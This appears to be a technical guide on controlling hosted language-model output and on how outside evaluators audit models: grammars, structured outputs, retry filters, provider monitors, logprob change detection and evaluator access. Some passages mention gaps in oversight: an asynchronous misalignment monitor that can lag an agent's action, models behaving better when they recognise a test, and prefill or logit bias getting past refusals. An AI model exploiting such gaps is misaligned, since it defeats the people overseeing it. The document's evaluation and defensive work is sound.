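A custom grammar can describe formats other than JSON. OpenAI's API reference of 24 November 2026 lists response formats for a custom grammar and for valid Python. According to the same reference, developers can also apply a grammar to the input of a custom tool, which can limit the instructions an agent sends to the tool.

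If an agent has a tool that runs database queries, the tool's grammar could allow only the word `SELECT`, a column from a fixed list, `FROM` and a table from another list. The agent could then read prices but couldn't write a command that deletes them. The database account should also lack permission to delete anything, since the grammar restricts only this one tool and the agent may have other ways to reach the data.

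### Whether a fixed format lowers accuracy

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free-form answers with answers in formats such as JSON. Format restrictions lowered performance on reasoning tasks, and stricter restrictions generally lowered it more. On classification tasks, where a model only has to choose a label, a strict format sometimes helped.

Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the answer before the explanation, so it had to answer before writing any reasoning.

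*Say What You Mean* (Kurt, 2024) disputed the result, arguing that the original prompts for the structured and unstructured conditions weren't comparable. When Kurt repeated three of the reasoning tasks with Llama 3 8B and revised prompts, structured answers did slightly better on all three. He wrote the article for .txt, which makes a structured generation library and had a commercial interest in that outcome, but his objection to the prompts is still valid.

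Two later papers suggest that the design of the format matters more than the constraint. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Structured Outputs from Language Models*, found that constrained decoding improved results by up to 4%, even on school arithmetic. Some of these researchers work on Guidance, one of the tools they compared. Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, argue that a grammar that allows only the final answer limits a model's ability to reason. Their method lets the model reason freely and applies the grammar only where it is needed. It raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points over the alternatives they tested.

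A developer can apply this finding by placing a "reasoning" field before "answer" in the schema. OpenAI returns fields in the order the schema lists them, so the model writes its reasoning before it answers. For example, a schema for a refund decision could list the purchase date, the relevant rule and an explanation before the decision.

This probably matters less for models that reason before they write the visible answer, because the format should constrain only the final step. It matters more for GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6.1 Terra with reasoning effort set to "none". None of the four papers tested GPT-6, so a developer should compare results on the same questions with and without the schema.

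### Asking for a decision instead of text

OpenAI's Decisions API replaces much of what developers did with forced labels. The developer sends text, images or structured data with a set of questions, and the API returns typed answers and probabilities. OpenAI released it in beta on 6 October 2026 and made it generally available on 22 October, with GPT-6 Luna as its model.

Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026) describes three types of question:

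- A predicate returns the probability that a statement is true, such as 0.9 for visible damage to a product.
- A choice selects one of the developer's options, such as a refund, an exchange or a repair.
- A score places the input on a scale that the developer defines, such as the severity of the damage.

With a predicate, the developer can adjust the threshold without calculating a logit bias, because the application compares the returned probability directly with the threshold.

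For a choice, the API also returns a probability and a confidence value. In an example from TuttoTech's *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026), a customer complains about paying twice for an order, and the model selects the billing department with a probability of 0.95 and a confidence of 0.93. TuttoTech doesn't explain how the two numbers differ. The application can automatically forward messages that score above a chosen threshold and send the rest to a person.

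According to TuttoTech, OpenAI recommends including an option such as "other" because the API can't return an answer that the developer left out. A schema needs such an option for the same reason.

A score is the average of the scale's levels, weighted by their probabilities. On a scale from 1 to 3, probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 give a score of 2.1. The average can hide disagreement, because an even split between levels 1 and 3 gives a score of 2, the same as a probability of 1 on level 2. If an even split needs a human reviewer, a separate predicate for each level is safer.

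OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and nothing for output, so a question about a 500-token message costs about $0.00005. GPT-6 Luna has the same input price in the ordinary API, where a single output token adds almost nothing, so the main advantage for one question is speed. The saving can be larger when asking many questions about the same message, because a request can contain up to 400 questions that share an input.

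UA.News' *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers*, relaying a TechCrunch report, quotes OpenAI's head of API as saying the delay is 100 to 180 milliseconds in some tasks, down from one to three seconds. Speak, an early customer that makes AI language tutors, reported a reduction from 1.4 seconds to 0.13. The same article places OpenAI's model eighth and fourteenth on two rankings of decision models, so developers may find a better one elsewhere.

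None of these reports includes a test of calibration, so developers should check the probabilities on labelled examples, as with forced labels. OpenAI has retuned GPT-6 Luna for this API, and its probabilities may be better.

### Filtering an answer and trying again

A text filter works with every hosted model. The application searches the answer for banned words and requests a new answer if it finds any. Unlike a token ban, the search finds a word however the model split it into tokens, and it can match only whole words if needed.

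If the application shows only answers that pass, no string on the list reaches the user. A plain search still misses synonyms, misspellings and words with hyphens between the letters, which matters if users are trying to get around the filter. For a banned subject, the application can use the Decisions API to check whether the answer mentions it, but some answers that do will pass by mistake.

The number of calls depends on how often the word appears. If a fraction p of answers is acceptable and attempts are independent, the application needs 1/p calls on average. It should also limit the number of calls, because some requests will almost never produce an acceptable answer.

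| Answers with the banned word | Average calls, no limit | No acceptable answer after three calls |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 0.01% |
| 50% | 2 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 73% |

When the application reaches the limit, it can return a fixed message or remove the word from the response. Without such a fallback, a user who asks for the definition of "rabbit" could trigger repeated failed attempts.

Retrying also works only if the answers vary. At a temperature of 0, the model would probably write the same forbidden word each time. Models that accept only the default temperature cause no difficulty here. On other models, the application can raise the temperature or add an instruction that names the word it found.

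Prompts and filters work well together. If an instruction raises the share of acceptable answers from 50% to 97%, the average number of calls needed to get an acceptable answer falls from 2 to 1.03, and the filter catches the 3% of answers that are still unacceptable.

### Why a ban and a retry give different answers

Suppose a model is explaining how to reheat soup and the developer forbids "microwave". The model starts with "Put it in the" (A) or "Warm it in a" (B), each 50% of the time. After A, it continues with "microwave" 90% of the time and "oven" 10%. After B, it continues with "microwave" 10% of the time and "pan" 90%.

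A token ban doesn't affect the choice of opening, because neither opening contains the forbidden word. Half the answers still begin with A, and masking "microwave" makes all of those end in "oven". A retry discards the whole answer, so it removes most of the answers that begin with A.

| Answer | No restriction | Ban | Retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put it in the microwave | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Put it in the oven | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
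| Warm it in a microwave | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Warm it in a pan | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Only half of the original answers are acceptable, so retrying takes two calls on average. Retrying raises the probability of the oven answer to 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.10 and of the pan answer to 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.90, so the pan is still nine times as likely as the oven. Under the ban the two are equally likely, and half of the users get the oven answer, which the model originally gave only 5% of the time.

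A backtracking sampler has the same problem as the ban here, because it returns only to the start of "microwave" and keeps the "Put it in the" that the model has already written.

Constrained decoding can distort answers in the same way, because each mask is based only on whether the next token is allowed, not on how likely the model is to finish well afterwards. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) aims to correct this by sampling valid answers in the proportions that retrying would give, while discarding less text.

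Their algorithm keeps an estimate of the share of the probability after each opening that leads to valid answers. Every estimate starts at 1, so in the soup example the sampler first chooses A and B with a probability of 0.5 each. Once it has tried A and found that 90% of the continuations are forbidden, it lowers A's estimate to 0.1. The weights become 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for A and 0.5 for B, which gives A a probability of about 0.09. After it has also tried B, the weights are 0.05 and 0.45, and the probabilities reach the correct 0.1 and 0.9.

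Real grammars have far more than two openings, so the estimates can take many samples to converge. The algorithm also needs the model's probabilities at every step, which makes it suited to open-weight models. On a hosted model that doesn't provide those probabilities, retrying is the simple way to get the same proportions.

The difference matters most to someone who generates many answers and studies how often each occurs, such as a researcher simulating survey responses, because a ban could make a rare opinion look common. For a single recipe, the developer may accept the distortion to guarantee an answer on the first attempt.

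### What filtering does to streaming, delay and cost

Many applications stream an answer, displaying each part as the model writes it. A filter that checks the whole answer first prevents this. If a model takes half a second to begin and then writes 50 tokens per second, the user waits 8.5 seconds to see any of a filtered 400-token answer, or 17 if the first attempt fails, compared with half a second when the answer is streamed.

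For a short list of exact phrases, the application can stream most of the text and hold back just enough to recognise a banned phrase. At 50 tokens per second, holding back six tokens adds about 0.12 seconds of delay. But if the phrase appears in the last paragraph, the user has already read the earlier ones. Without prefill, the application can't ask the model to continue from that point, so it has to delete the phrase, stop the answer or replace text that is already on the screen.

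Checking a long document one part at a time reduces how much text has to be regenerated. Suppose a report has 20 paragraphs and each has a 5% chance of containing a banned word. Only 36% of reports would pass, so if the application retried the whole report after each failure, the model would generate about 56 paragraphs on average. If the application requested and checked each paragraph separately, the model would generate about 21. This requires more calls, and the model must receive the earlier paragraphs each time to keep the report coherent.

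Hidden reasoning makes a retry more expensive because the model has to reason again. At GPT-6.1 Sol's price of $10 per million output tokens, an answer with 2,000 reasoning tokens and 400 visible ones costs $0.024. A 1,000-token prompt adds $0.002, and caching the prompt would save at most $0.0019 per retry.

Repairing the answer can be much cheaper than generating it again. The application could send the 400-token text to GPT-6 Luna with reasoning switched off and ask for a version without the banned word. With a 100-token instruction, this would cost about $0.00025, roughly a hundredth of a full retry. The weaker model might also change a fact, so this suits marketing text better than medical advice. The application still has to search the new version for the banned word.

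A retry can replace text, but it can't undo an action such as sending an email. Checking only the agent's final answer is therefore too late, and the application has to check and approve each tool call before it runs.

### Checks that the provider runs

Providers offer checks for harmful content and behaviour, which differ in purpose from a developer's own ban list. OpenAI describes its moderation endpoint as a way to identify harmful content in text and images. A developer can send each answer to it before displaying it, but the endpoint is of little use against harmless words such as "rabbit" or "microwave", which a recipe site or word game may need to exclude.

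Misalignment monitoring checks for problems in a model's behaviour during agent work. OpenAI introduced it with GPT-6 Astra for supported requests in the Responses API. The monitor runs asynchronously, so an agent might complete an action before it responds. It can trigger a safety alert or stop a conversation for review, so developers also need to plan for conversations that stop partway through a task.

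OpenAI also offers automatic review of an agent's requests before it acts. Since 30 October 2026, eligible projects in the Agents API, OpenAI's service for running agents, have been able to turn on this feature, which uses a model to approve or deny supported tool and permission requests based on the purpose of the conversation and the risk. OpenAI charges for the extra tokens. The reviewing model can make mistakes, so a fixed rule in the application is safer for actions that an agent must never take.

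The moderation endpoint, the monitor and the reviewer can all miss things, and the provider can change them. Developers whose application depends on one of them should rerun their tests regularly, as they would for logit bias.

### Moving the task to an open-weight model

A developer who runs an open-weight model has the full set of controls, including the watermarking and guidance methods that have no good substitute on a hosted model that offers neither token probabilities nor prefill.

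The developer then has to run the model or find a host that exposes these controls. The cost depends heavily on how much text the application produces. Suppose a suitable server costs $2 per hour, or $48 per day, whether or not anyone uses it. That $48 would buy 4.8 million output tokens from GPT-6.1 Sol or 96 million from GPT-6 Luna, excluding input costs. To match Luna's price, the server would have to produce more than 1,100 tokens per second around the clock, so getting these controls is a better reason to move than saving money.

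A developer may not need to move the whole task to an open-weight model. A hosted model can do the difficult reasoning and write a draft, and a smaller open-weight model can rewrite it under a strict token ban. The second model only has to rephrase the text without changing its meaning. This adds a delay and a second system to maintain, and the developer has to check the rewrite against the draft for errors.

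### Choosing a method

The table assumes that the hosted model doesn't accept logit bias.

| Need | Method to try first | What it ensures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer stock phrases | List them in the prompt | Nothing | Some will still appear |
| A word that must never reach the user | Prompt, text search and retry, with a fallback | No listed string appears | Delay and limited streaming |
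| No discussion of a subject | Prompt and a classifier | Depends on the classifier's accuracy | Missed cases and false alarms |
| Data that a program can read | Structured Outputs | The schema, unless the answer is refused or cut off | Values can be wrong |
| One label from a list | Decisions API, choice | One of the listed options | Needs an "other" option |
| An adjustable threshold | Decisions API, predicate | A probability for each input | Calibration needs testing |
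| Limits on an agent's tool | Grammar for the tool's input, plus restricted permissions | Only permitted commands reach the tool | Other tools need their own limits |
| Detection of harmful content | Moderation endpoint and the developer's own tests | Nothing | The provider decides what it detects |
| The original proportions among acceptable answers | Retry the whole answer | The same relative frequencies, without a limit on attempts | Expensive if few answers are acceptable |
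| A different bias at every token | Open-weight model | Full control of the sampler | The developer has to run it or find a host |

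## What restricted access means for outside evaluators

Developers who need token-level control can switch to an open-weight model, but evaluators studying a hosted model have to test that model. Many evaluations need only the model's text and actions. For example, an evaluator can find out whether an agent can break into a test server by checking the server. Token probabilities matter when a few answers would miss what the evaluator wants to measure.

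### What token probabilities add to a test

On a multiple-choice test, an evaluator can ask for a single letter and read the probabilities of A, B, C and D from one response. Suppose a model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.60 on each of 1,000 questions. If the evaluator samples one answer per question, the score has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points from chance alone. Averaging the probabilities of the correct letters gives 60% without that random variation.

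Probabilities can also show progress before the score changes. If the probability of the right answer to a dangerous chemistry question rises from 0.01 to 0.20 between two versions of a model, the newer version may still get it wrong every time under greedy decoding.

This advantage mostly disappears when the model reasons first. Once the reasoning has arrived at "B", the probability of writing "B" is close to 1, even if another run would have ended in "C". The evaluator has to repeat the question several times with or without logprobs, so it matters less here that GPT-6 models don't provide them during reasoning.

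When an API returns token probabilities and the model answers without reasoning first, an evaluator can use a single call to measure how strongly the model favours an answer, then compare that with how often such answers are right. If the API returns only text, the evaluator can ask the model to state its confidence, or repeat the question and count how often the answers agree. If 12 of 20 answers agree, the estimate of 60% has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

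Rare outputs are much harder to study from text. If a model gave a certain dangerous answer once in a million requests, a service that handles 10 million requests a day would produce it about ten times daily, but an evaluator who samples 10,000 answers would have only a 1% chance of seeing it. With logprobs, the evaluator can multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Three tokens at 0.01 each give one in a million. This covers only one exact wording, so the total risk is higher if the model could phrase the answer in other ways. The calculation also requires prefill or the `echo` option that OpenAI blocked, because the evaluator needs probabilities for text that the model would hardly ever write.

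A logit bias can make rare answers common enough to study. Suppose the dangerous answers all begin with a token that has a probability of 0.001. A bias of +5 raises this to 0.13, so 1,000 requests produce about 130 answers that begin with that token instead of one. If 13 of them are dangerous, the evaluator divides by about 130, the factor by which the bias raised the token's probability, and estimates 0.1 dangerous answers per 1,000 ordinary requests, or 1 in 10,000. This correction is exact only if the bias affects just the first token. A fixed bias map applies to every token, so the evaluator would also have to correct for its effect on later tokens.

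### Detecting that a model has changed

If a provider changes a model after an evaluation but keeps the same name, the results may no longer apply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues check for such changes by sending only the letter "x" and requesting one token of output with its logprobs.

Logprobs vary slightly between identical requests, so an auditor can't just check whether they are equal. The method works as follows:

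1. Collect ten responses from the earlier period and ten from the later one.
2. Average each token's logprob within each group.
3. Take the difference between the two averages for each token, ignore the sign, and average over all tokens.
4. Shuffle the 20 responses into two random groups many times and repeat the calculation each time.
5. If hardly any random split gives a difference as large as the real one, conclude that the model has changed.

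Suppose the average logprob of "cat" falls from −0.51 to −0.58 and that of "dog" rises from −1.39 to −1.30, an average difference of 0.08. If repeated requests normally vary by 0.01 or 0.02, ten responses from each period are more than enough to detect the change. The same change lowers the share of "cat" answers from 60% to 56%, and an auditor who sees only the text would need about 2,400 answers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

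Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made 58 altered versions of each model by fine-tuning it, removing some of its weights, or adding random noise to its weights. They compared their method with two that use only text, one that looks for changes in accuracy on 100 algebra questions and one that compares the wording of answers to 25 prompts. AUC here measures how well a method distinguishes changed models from unchanged ones.

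| Method | AUC | Smallest share of weights removed that it reliably detected | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | 1/1,024 or less | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 0.878 | 1/16 | $332 |
| Wording of answers | 0.670 | 1/2 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices. The clearest advantage of logprobs is their lower cost, since the confidence intervals for the first two AUC values overlap considerably. Logprobs could reveal a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but all three methods had trouble with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute and changes the weights much less. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

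Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. They had contacted four providers about earlier changes, and none confirmed one. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

The field study used a much stricter threshold than the laboratory test, to avoid false alarms. A change counted only if logprobs moved by more than 1.0 on average, a shift that makes a typical listed token about 2.7 times more or less likely. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no change by that standard, but smaller updates could have gone unnoticed. The method also doesn't identify the cause of a suspected change, which could be a new model, a different system prompt or new server software.

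### Checking which model a provider serves

A company that hosts an open-weight model could save money by serving a quantized copy, which stores the weights at lower precision, or by substituting a smaller model. Monitoring the API for changes would miss this if the company made the switch before monitoring began.

To detect a substitution, the auditor needs something to compare against. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that logprobs can reliably reveal quantization and minor version changes when the auditor has a reference copy of the model. The auditor can run an open-weight model locally as the reference, but only the provider has a copy of a proprietary model.

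Finlayson and colleagues suggest identifying a model by the space to which its projection matrix confines its outputs. In their tests on the open Pythia models, an output from one training checkpoint fitted that checkpoint's space but not those of the checkpoints before and after it. The method can also narrow down the cause of a change:

| What the auditor observes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
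| Same outputs, same space | No update |
| Different outputs, same space | New hidden prompt, or fine-tuning of only part of the model |
| Space changed in a few directions | LoRA fine-tuning |
| Space changed throughout | Full fine-tuning |

This audit uses the same data as model extraction, so defences against extraction also make it more expensive. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting the model's output space would cost about $410 with logprobs that respond to a bias, and about $16,000 without logprobs. The one-token method uses no bias, so OpenAI's change to logprobs in March 2024 did not affect it.

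### Limits of auditing from outside

The one-token method needs logprobs, which few APIs return. Chauvin and colleagues requested them from 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, and only 164 (23%) returned them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol never do. An auditor can monitor GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna with reasoning switched off. This would probably reveal a change to the weights but could miss a change that affects only the reasoning setting.

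Providers can also obstruct the test without removing logprobs. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models began rejecting requests made through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 output tokens, although OpenAI's own API still accepted them. This minimum is only a small obstacle, because generating 16 tokens would raise the cost in the table from $0.14 to less than $2 a year.

A dishonest provider could easily spot an audit that sends "x" every hour and route those requests to the original model. Auditors can use ordinary questions instead, since the wording of the prompt made little difference in the laboratory tests. Even so, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* finds no software method that works reliably against a determined provider. It describes trusted execution environments as the strongest protection. These are protected parts of a processor that can prove which program and weights they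 are running, but the provider has to install them and publish enough information for others to check the proof.

Tests that use only text work with every hosted model, but running them often costs more. Chauvin and colleagues mention one project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Reasoning adds to the cost. With 2,000 reasoning tokens per answer, a 100-question test costs $2 per run at GPT-6.1 Sol's price, or $730 a year if an auditor runs it daily. However, a benchmark measures something users care about, whereas a change in logprobs might not affect answer quality.

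### How much access an audit needs

Researchers disagree about whether outputs alone are enough for an audit. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that they aren't. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also includes the model's weights and internal calculations, so an evaluator can fine-tune the model to see which abilities its safety training conceals, or use the calculations to search for inputs that make it fail.

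Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues for deeper access because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it does in ordinary use, and its text would then give false reassurance. Logprobs would help only a little. They might show that a harmful answer was the second most likely, but a model that behaves differently during a test will usually have different token probabilities too. The argument therefore supports access to the model's internals more than access to logprobs or logit bias.

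*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and asks when an auditor needs more. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, are easy to repeat, show how the system behaves in practice, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. These advantages make a good case for using them to test what an agent can do, but a weaker case for using them to study rare outputs, which would require an impractical number of samples.

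The risk of extraction is a serious objection to offering full logits, or logprobs that reflect a logit bias, but a weak one to offering a short list of unbiased logprobs. Change detection and most multiple-choice scoring need only that short list, though it could still help a competitor distil the model.

Misuse is a better reason to restrict control over the output. An evaluator might use prefill or a logit bias to get past a refusal and see what the model would do without it, and a criminal could get past the refusal in the same way. Giving this control only to approved evaluators reduces the risk without preventing the test. However, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that deeper access also increases the risk of tampering and theft of the weights, so the provider still needs security measures.

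Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private, because a provider that can read them can train its next model on them or recognise the next audit. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluation is hard to trust unless both sides have privacy.

### Access for approved researchers

Under structured access, the provider keeps the weights on its own servers and decides what each group of users can do with the model. In their 2023 report *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager studied what researchers would need from such a system. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) claims that current APIs lack the depth and flexibility that much research requires, citing Bucknall and Trager's report and work by Casper and colleagues.

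In principle, structured access suits token-level controls well, because a provider can switch them on for one account without changing the public API. For example, a provider could give a researcher who studies refusals access to prefill and logit bias for six months, and limit the number of requests to slow extraction.

GPT-3 was an early example of structured access. According to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), it came with a programme for researchers in universities, government and civil society. The paper also raises the question of who is admitted, since a programme that favours well-known institutions would widen existing inequalities.

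Companies could also favour researchers who are unlikely to criticise them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that universities or other independent bodies review applicants first. The company would keep some control over access but would find it harder to reject a critic without giving a reason. The proposal concerns who gets access and doesn't guarantee logits to anyone.

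### What the EU code says about logits

The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are the most capable ones. Its Appendix 3.4 requires companies that sign the code to give evaluation teams adequate access, including, "as appropriate", access to activations, gradients and "logits (or other forms of raw model outputs)". Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to independent external evaluators.

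How much this guarantees depends on two definitions. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, which suggests that logits belong in every package. But "as appropriate" limits the list to what is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, so a company could argue that a particular test doesn't need them. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) presents the items as examples of adequate access, which is a weaker reading. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* criticises the Code for not defining what appropriate access means in practice.

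The appendix doesn't name logit bias, prefill or any other control over decoding. An evaluator who receives complete logits and can have the model continue any text could apply a bias locally, as with an open-weight model. They couldn't do this if they received logits only for the answers the model itself writes.

Other terms of the Code may be just as useful. Evaluators should get the model version with the fewest safety measures, which removes much of the need to use logit bias to get past refusals. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It also forbids companies from storing or analysing an evaluator's inputs and outputs without permission, which addresses the privacy problem.

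The Code doesn't require a company to use an external evaluator if its model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Access can also involve background checks and limits on the rate of output. Companies can comply with the EU's AI Act without following the Code, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026.

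### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun receiving this access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

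Anthropic is setting up three levels of access. At the first level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level. At the second, evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require limited redactions. METR is at the third, with similar publication rights and much wider access.

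The report doesn't mention logits or control over decoding. If Anthropic's risk teams can use them, METR probably can too. But Anthropic doesn't give METR access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Complete logits reveal the model's hidden dimension, which is part of its architecture, so Anthropic has a reason to withhold them. A list of the top 20 logprobs wouldn't reveal the hidden dimension.

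On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The terms cover checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems. Goodfire will also analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, which suggests that it could probably obtain logits too, although OpenAI may let it see only selected measurements.

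Both arrangements are voluntary, and the companies choose their evaluators. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, also has a commercial partnership with the company. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have significant business ties of this kind to the companies they assess.

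Readers may also be unable to check what an evaluator with special access reports. In November 2026, METR published a separate review of the pace of Anthropic's research, based on internal data and interviews. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's many redactions made METR's work harder for others to verify. He said they were necessary to protect commercial secrets and to avoid helping others speed up. By contrast, anyone with an account can repeat a logprob test on a public API.

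Special access is also poorly suited to detecting substitution, because customers might receive something different from what the company's internal systems run. To check that, the evaluator has to send requests from an ordinary account that the provider can't link to the audit.

### Why developers don't get the same access

Letting METR read every logit wouldn't help a company that wants to add a watermark or a guidance model to its own product. An evaluator needs access for a few weeks or months, on a limited number of prompts, while a safety layer that works token by token needs it for every customer request, for as long as the product exists. A provider can also supervise six evaluators in its office much more easily than thousands of developers.

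The table shows what was publicly known about each arrangement at the end of November 2026.

| Arrangement | Who gets access | Logits or logprobs | Control over decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Any customer | Up to 20 logprobs on some OpenAI models | Varies by model and endpoint |
| Structured access | Approved researchers | Set by each programme | Set by each programme |
| EU Code | Internal and independent evaluation teams | Logits, "as appropriate" | Not named |
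| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | METR, with narrower access for SecureBio | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Open-weight model | Anyone who can run it | Full logits | Full |

Developers also have to detect model changes themselves. A content filter with a tuned threshold can start missing unsafe messages after an update, even if an evaluator has approved the new model. If the API returns logprobs, the developer can run the one-token test every hour for a few dollars a year at most, and repeat the filter's own tests whenever the one-token test detects a change. For GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't return logprobs, the developer can run a fixed set of labelled messages every day and watch for a rise in errors.
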